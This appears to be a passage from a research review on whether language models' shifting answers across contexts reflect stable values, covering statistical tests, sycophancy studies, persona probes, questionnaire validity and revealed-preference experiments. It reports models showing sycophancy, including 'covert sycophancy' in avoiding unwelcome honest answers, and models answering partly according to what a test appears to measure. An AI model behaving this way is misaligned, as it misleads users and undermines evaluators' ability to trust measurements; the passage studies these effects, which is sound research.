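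The estimate also changed with small decisions about the data. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and 0.00 before Gringras excluded faulty records. All three intervals still included zero. Gringras projected that eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.51, but based that projection on the same five models.

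The interval comes from resampling the models, which is crude with only five. Only about 4% of resamples contain all five models, and a typical one contains three or four different models. Collecting more answers from each model wouldn't help much.

Large shifts in individual models can also cancel out in an average. Under map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted sycophancy fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4, while the average change across models was 0.24 points. A researcher with five or six models should therefore report each model's results separately. Thousands of answers can establish that Claude's answers shift in a particular context, but five models are too few to show how common such shifts are across models.

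A larger sample of models helps make the estimates more stable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) removed each of 54 models in turn, and its variance components hardly changed. According to the paper, this does not test how well a new model's results can be predicted. Such a prediction would require the new model to resemble those in the sample and to take some of the same tests.

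## When a predictable shift is evidence of a value

Suppose that in the experiment on personal autonomy, one model's predicted shift in news articles recurs with the held-out wordings and questions. The shift is then systematic, but it may not mean that the model values autonomy more when it writes news.

### Six explanations and how to separate them

| Explanation of the shift | What it predicts that the others don't | Test |
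|---|---|---|
| Response style | The shift follows the position or direction of the answers, whatever they mean | Reverse the options and the questions in every context |
| Guess at what the user or genre expects | The shift follows signs of what readers want | Keep the news task and change only the readers' apparent views |
| Played character | Answers on unrelated topics move together, towards those of a typical journalist | Assign the character without the task, and the task with another character |
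| Changed reading of the question | The shift disappears when the question leaves no room for interpretation | Spell out the meaning in every context |
| Structured factual error | The model's factual estimates shift too, by enough to explain its choices | Measure the estimates in every context |
| Context-indexed value | The trade-off changes although facts, meaning and readers' views stay the same | Vary how much of one value the model must give up for the other |

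The reversed questions make *response style* an unlikely explanation in this example. In studies without such questions, reversing the order of the answer options is a quick check. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, did this with 17 models on tests of sexism, racism and morality. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, slightly above the 17% expected from choosing at random among six options.

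A researcher can test for a *guess at expectations* by keeping the user's situation fixed and changing only the social cues. *SyPS* (2026) does this with eight versions of each message, including ones in which the user sounds confident or upset. But some cues carry real information. A user's remark that everyone else agrees, for example, may be evidence about the case.

Another test gives a model the same conflict twice, told once from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) counts the model as morally sycophantic if it finds the person asking not at fault both times. This count needs a baseline, because a model that clears 70% of people regardless of who is asking would clear both sides 49% of the time if its answers were independent. Describing the same two people in the third person would show how much of the leniency depends on who is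 asking.

Researchers can also have the model state its assumptions about the user, as in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026). According to *Social Priors* (2026), that study found a correlation of 0.62 between assuming that users want emotional support and giving them validating replies. In a follow-up with 300 requests for advice, *Social Priors* found a correlation of 0.31 for the unmodified model, so stated assumptions accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in validation.

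A *played character* is harder to separate from a context-indexed value. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activations, to predict which tasks Gemma 3 27B would choose in its usual assistant role. When they told the model to play an evil character, its preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but the probe's predictions still correlated at 0.24 with the character's preferences. Adding or subtracting the probe's direction in the activations moved the probability of choosing a task between about 95% and 5%, averaged over six characters.

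Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of an underlying preference that persisted across all the characters a model played. If there is none, playing a character may be how a model comes to have different values in different contexts, rather than an alternative explanation for its shifting answers. But their prompts described the characters explicitly, and an instruction to write a news article doesn't describe one. A researcher would still have to show that the instruction leads the model to play a character.

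If the answers shift because the model interprets the question differently in some contexts, such as taking a moral question as a legal one, adding "morally, whatever the law says" to the question in every context should remove the shift.

For *structured factual error*, the researcher has to separate beliefs from preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for medical diagnoses. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient is ill, $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing an illness and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. If deferring the decision isn't an option, minimising the expected cost means diagnosing illness when

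$$p>\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a model should diagnose the illness when its probability is above 20%. A model that diagnoses it in one context but not in another may weigh the two errors the same way in both, but estimate the probability at 30% in the first and 10% in the second. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked models for the probability and the decision separately, then calculated which weighting of the two errors best fitted the decisions.

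Giving a model the correct facts can change more than its beliefs. When Yamin and colleagues supplied the true probabilities, the four models they tested became more decisive, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. Predictions of how much the decisions would improve if only the beliefs changed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. A better test is to measure the model's estimates in each context and check whether one set of penalties can explain all its choices.

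A *context-indexed value* should appear as a change in the trade-off the model makes. Suppose a researcher varies how many months of life a patient would lose by refusing a treatment, keeping all other facts and definitions the same. The researcher finds that the model supports the refusal up to a loss of three months when asked the question without context, and up to nine months in the context of a news article. If this holds for every option order and every description of the readers, the model gives autonomy more weight in news articles. The evidence would be stronger if the difference also appeared in the articles the model writes.

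Asking the model why its answer changed is unreliable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options with four graded attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple regression predicted 80.4% of new choices, but its most influential attribute matched the one the model named only 61% of the time. Some mismatches may be errors in the regression. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from a description of a situation, and the correlations between their predictions and their behaviour were only 0.04 to 0.22.

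### Good and bad reasons for a different answer

A model with unchanged values should sometimes answer differently when the stakes change. In the medical example, suppose a second disease is so mild that missing it is no worse than a false alarm. The threshold rises from 20% to 50%, so a patient with a 30% chance of each disease should get a positive diagnosis for the first and a negative one for the second.

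The order of the options is never a good reason to change an answer, but some cases involving purchases are less obvious. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose the premium option 248% more often when a purchase was described as a special treat instead of a normal one, and 36% more often when the buyer paid with a gift card instead of a checking account. Describing the purchase as a treat gives information about what the buyer wants, but the payment method arguably doesn't, since a dollar buys the same amount from either source. The payment method affects people's choices too, so a model's shift isn't necessarily justified just because people shift the same way.

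People disagree about whether the audience should matter. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's replies should adapt to the user's state of mind, but judgments of a reply's quality should not. They compare the model to a professor, who should reassure an anxious student and get straight to the point with a confident one. Someone grading the professor's teaching, however, shouldn't mark it down because the students were struggling.

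One study found that three chat models gave similar replies to six psychological types of user, but three reward models, which score replies during training, scored identical replies differently depending on the user's type. When the user was described as distressed, one reward model gave scores 0.76 standard deviations higher than with no description of the user, and another gave scores 1.12 standard deviations lower.

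Moral questions are harder to settle this way. A writer may leave details about euthanasia out of a school essay because children will read it, but their age doesn't seem relevant to whether euthanasia is acceptable. But someone who believes that morality depends on a community's norms might accept a different answer for readers in another country.

Statistics alone can't show whether a predictable shift is evidence of a value. A 30-point shift caused by higher stakes and one caused by option order can have the same variance component and pass the same held-out tests. Someone has to judge which differences between contexts should matter, preferably before seeing the results.

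### Whether measured values predict behaviour

If a questionnaire measures a model's values, its scores should help predict what the model does in ordinary tasks. Jung and colleagues paired each test with such a task. For sexism, they compared the gendered words in reference letters for men and women. For racism, they compared the neighbourhoods that models recommended to white and Black users. For morality, they scored the models' advice on realistic dilemmas.

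The test scores correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour in the tasks. For sexism and racism, the models that behaved with the most bias tended to get the least biased scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, but its letters for women used many words like "warm".

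Each test had only one matching task, and counting words is a narrow measure of sexism. The behavioural comparison included only 16 models, so the exact correlations are uncertain, though a strong positive relationship would probably still have shown up.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared two values questionnaires with a behavioural measure of the same values. The measure used 104 everyday queries, each with five possible replies. Ratings from 681 people had linked many of these replies to values such as benevolence and power. For eight open-weight models, the researchers calculated how probable each reply was, then averaged the log-probabilities of the replies linked to each value. The two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the reply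 probabilities were only 0.31 and 0.28.

Part of the reason may be that models can recognise what a questionnaire measures. Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make this less obvious, for instance by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who prolongs conversations. The share of variance in answers explained by the trait an item was meant to measure then fell from 49% to 24% for the personality items. For the values items, the fall from 53% to 43% was less certain. We would expect this pattern if models answer partly according to what the test appears to measure.

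The study also shows that a shift on a questionnaire may not carry over to other behaviour. For example, instructions to answer as an older or a left-wing person moved the questionnaire scores in roughly the same direction as real differences between groups of people. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction and 0 means no relationship, the average was 0.60 for the longer values questionnaire but −0.03 for the reply probabilities.

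The probability of a reply also depends on its length and phrasing, which are unrelated to values. Song and colleagues adjusted for length, and the gap between the two methods remained. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods can agree in principle. But even in the human ratings, the values explained only about 8% of the variance between replies, so any pattern to find in the models was weak.

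Games provide somewhat better evidence of consistent preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had three open-weight models play three games about shared resources. Apart from a scaling constant, their utility function is

$$U=\theta_m\big[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\big]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E$$

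Here $X$ is the model's own payoff, $Y$ is its partner's and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weight on money is $\theta_m$, and a share $\theta_a$ of that weight goes to the partner's payoff. The weights on equality and the environment are $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$. All of these were fitted together with habits such as repeating the previous move or planning only one step ahead.

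Abels and colleagues also estimated the weights from 15 separate choice tasks, in which the models gave more weight to their partners and the environment than they did in the games. Those estimates didn't consistently predict play in the games, but a fit from one game did help predict choices in the others. However, the fitted habits carried over along with the weights, so some of this success may come from habits rather than values.

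A preference for an outcome may also fail to motivate a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If their work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that they had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, because work done after an explicit instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of the time. The outcomes did have some effect, since work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached.

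This is evidence against treating a ranking of outcomes as a set of motives. A ranking could still guide a model when it has to choose between the outcomes themselves. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, studied real choices of this kind, in which 20 models picked one of two tasks and then started work on it. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't welcome. By the paper's estimate, they would pick such a question over an otherwise identical one only 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy". It suggests that guessing what users want can itself become a stable preference, which makes the distinction between two of the explanations in the table less clear.

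A mismatch between a model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour is evidence against using one score to predict behaviour in every setting, but not against context-indexed values, because answering a questionnaire is also a context. A fairer test of context-indexed values would measure how much weight a model gives autonomy when writing news, then check whether this predicts the content of its articles.

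### How much people vary from one context to another

People's expressed values also depend on context, so variation alone can't show that a model has no values. Harry and colleagues tried to measure this dependence using 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, each of whom had posted in three communities. They extracted features from each post in two ways, using word lists and GPT-4o. GPT-4o then used the features to answer questionnaires as the post's writer might. Across 26 measures of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk, 72–74% of the variance was within people rather than between them.

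An obvious objection is that much of the variation within people may be measurement error. The researchers' own model of a score is

$$\psi_{u,c}=\tau_u+\sigma_{u,c}+\epsilon_{u,c}$$

where $\tau_u$ is the stable trait of person $u$, $\sigma_{u,c}$ is that person's state in community $c$, and $\epsilon_{u,c}$ is error. With one post per person in each community, the last two terms can't be separated, so the 72–74% includes both.

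Harry and colleagues reply that the figure is similar for all 26 measures and both extraction methods, and that the differences between communities make sense. Posts about personal finance, for example, show more concern with security. This pattern is good evidence that some of the variation is real, but it doesn't show how much. The figure could also be similar because the measures and methods have similar amounts of error.

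Another of their results makes the objection much stronger. When the two methods scored the same posts on the same measure, the average correlation was only 0.06. If both methods captured the same traits and states with independent errors, this correlation would equal the share of the variance that isn't error. Harry and colleagues attribute the low figure to differences in calibration, but differences in average or spread don't affect correlations. The methods may capture different things, but then it is unclear which measures the person's values.

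The 26–28% of variance between people may also be mostly error. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error in the three-post averages inflates it. Without a correction, random scores would produce 25%, because an average of three unrelated scores has a third of the variance of a single score, and ⅓ / (⅓ + 1) = 0.25. If the published figures are uncorrected, the true share is about 2–5%.

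The study therefore doesn't establish how much people's values vary with context. Collecting several posts by each person in the same community would help, as repeated runs do for language models.

Even if we could trust the 74% figure, it wouldn't prove that people lack values. If the other 26% were stable, averages over ten contexts would have a reliability of about 0.78. Variation between contexts can also be part of someone's character, as the children's stable profiles in Mischel and Shoda's study suggest. A teacher who is gentle with shy pupils and strict with bullies may be acting on one principle. Whether variation reflects a value depends on whether the pattern recurs and whether the person has good reasons for it, so there is no particular share of variance beyond which people stop having values.

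### What would count against each position

The case for *one utility with error* is that a single ranking predicts most choices, and predicts them better in more capable models. Wang and colleagues found this with real choices between questions. More capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67), and excluding models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation only slightly, to −0.60. For choices between occupational tasks, however, excluding such models left little evidence of a trend.

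The strongest evidence against this position would be a preference that reverses between contexts, and reverses again when the questions are reworded, while the stakes, facts and meaning stay the same. A defender could reply that preventing a death in a school essay and preventing one in a news article are different outcomes, each with its own utility. But if every context creates new outcomes, a single utility function can fit any pattern of choices and no longer predicts anything.

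The view that a model has *a family of context-conditioned stances* explains why some shifts recur when researchers reword the task, as in the experiments by Trhlik and colleagues. Gilg and colleagues found that one internal direction tracked different preferences under different characters, which suggests how such stances could work. This view requires contexts to fall into general kinds. If two news-writing tasks differed from each other as much as a news article differs from a school essay, the model would have a separate answer for each prompt rather than a stance for each kind of task.

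The view that a model holds *several rankings at once* can explain why it disagrees with itself when the prompt and context are identical. The first two positions have to treat that disagreement as noise. In tests by Chawla and colleagues, mixtures of rankings usually predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did. Clear violations of the triangle condition within a single prompt format would be the strongest evidence against this view. Wasson and colleagues found many choice sets that no mixture fits exactly, although some may have come close. It would also count against the view if related choices made in the same run were independent of each other.

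The position that there is *no stable value to find* draws on the instrument effects reported by Khan and colleagues and by Hung, and on how models answer when they don't have to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to choose in both tasks, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" to the abstract questions, because only its clearer preferences then counted. When models could also give these answers to the dilemmas, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below.

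Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers to the abstract questions were neutral. These answers suggest a lack of values only if "Depends" means indifference, and a model whose values depend on context should also answer "Depends" when no context is given. A researcher could distinguish the two by supplying the missing details and checking whether the model then makes the same choice repeatedly. The strongest evidence against this position would be preferences that recurred across very different instruments and predicted the model's behaviour in ordinary work. Hung's results for human oversight do recur across instruments, but they come from only five models.
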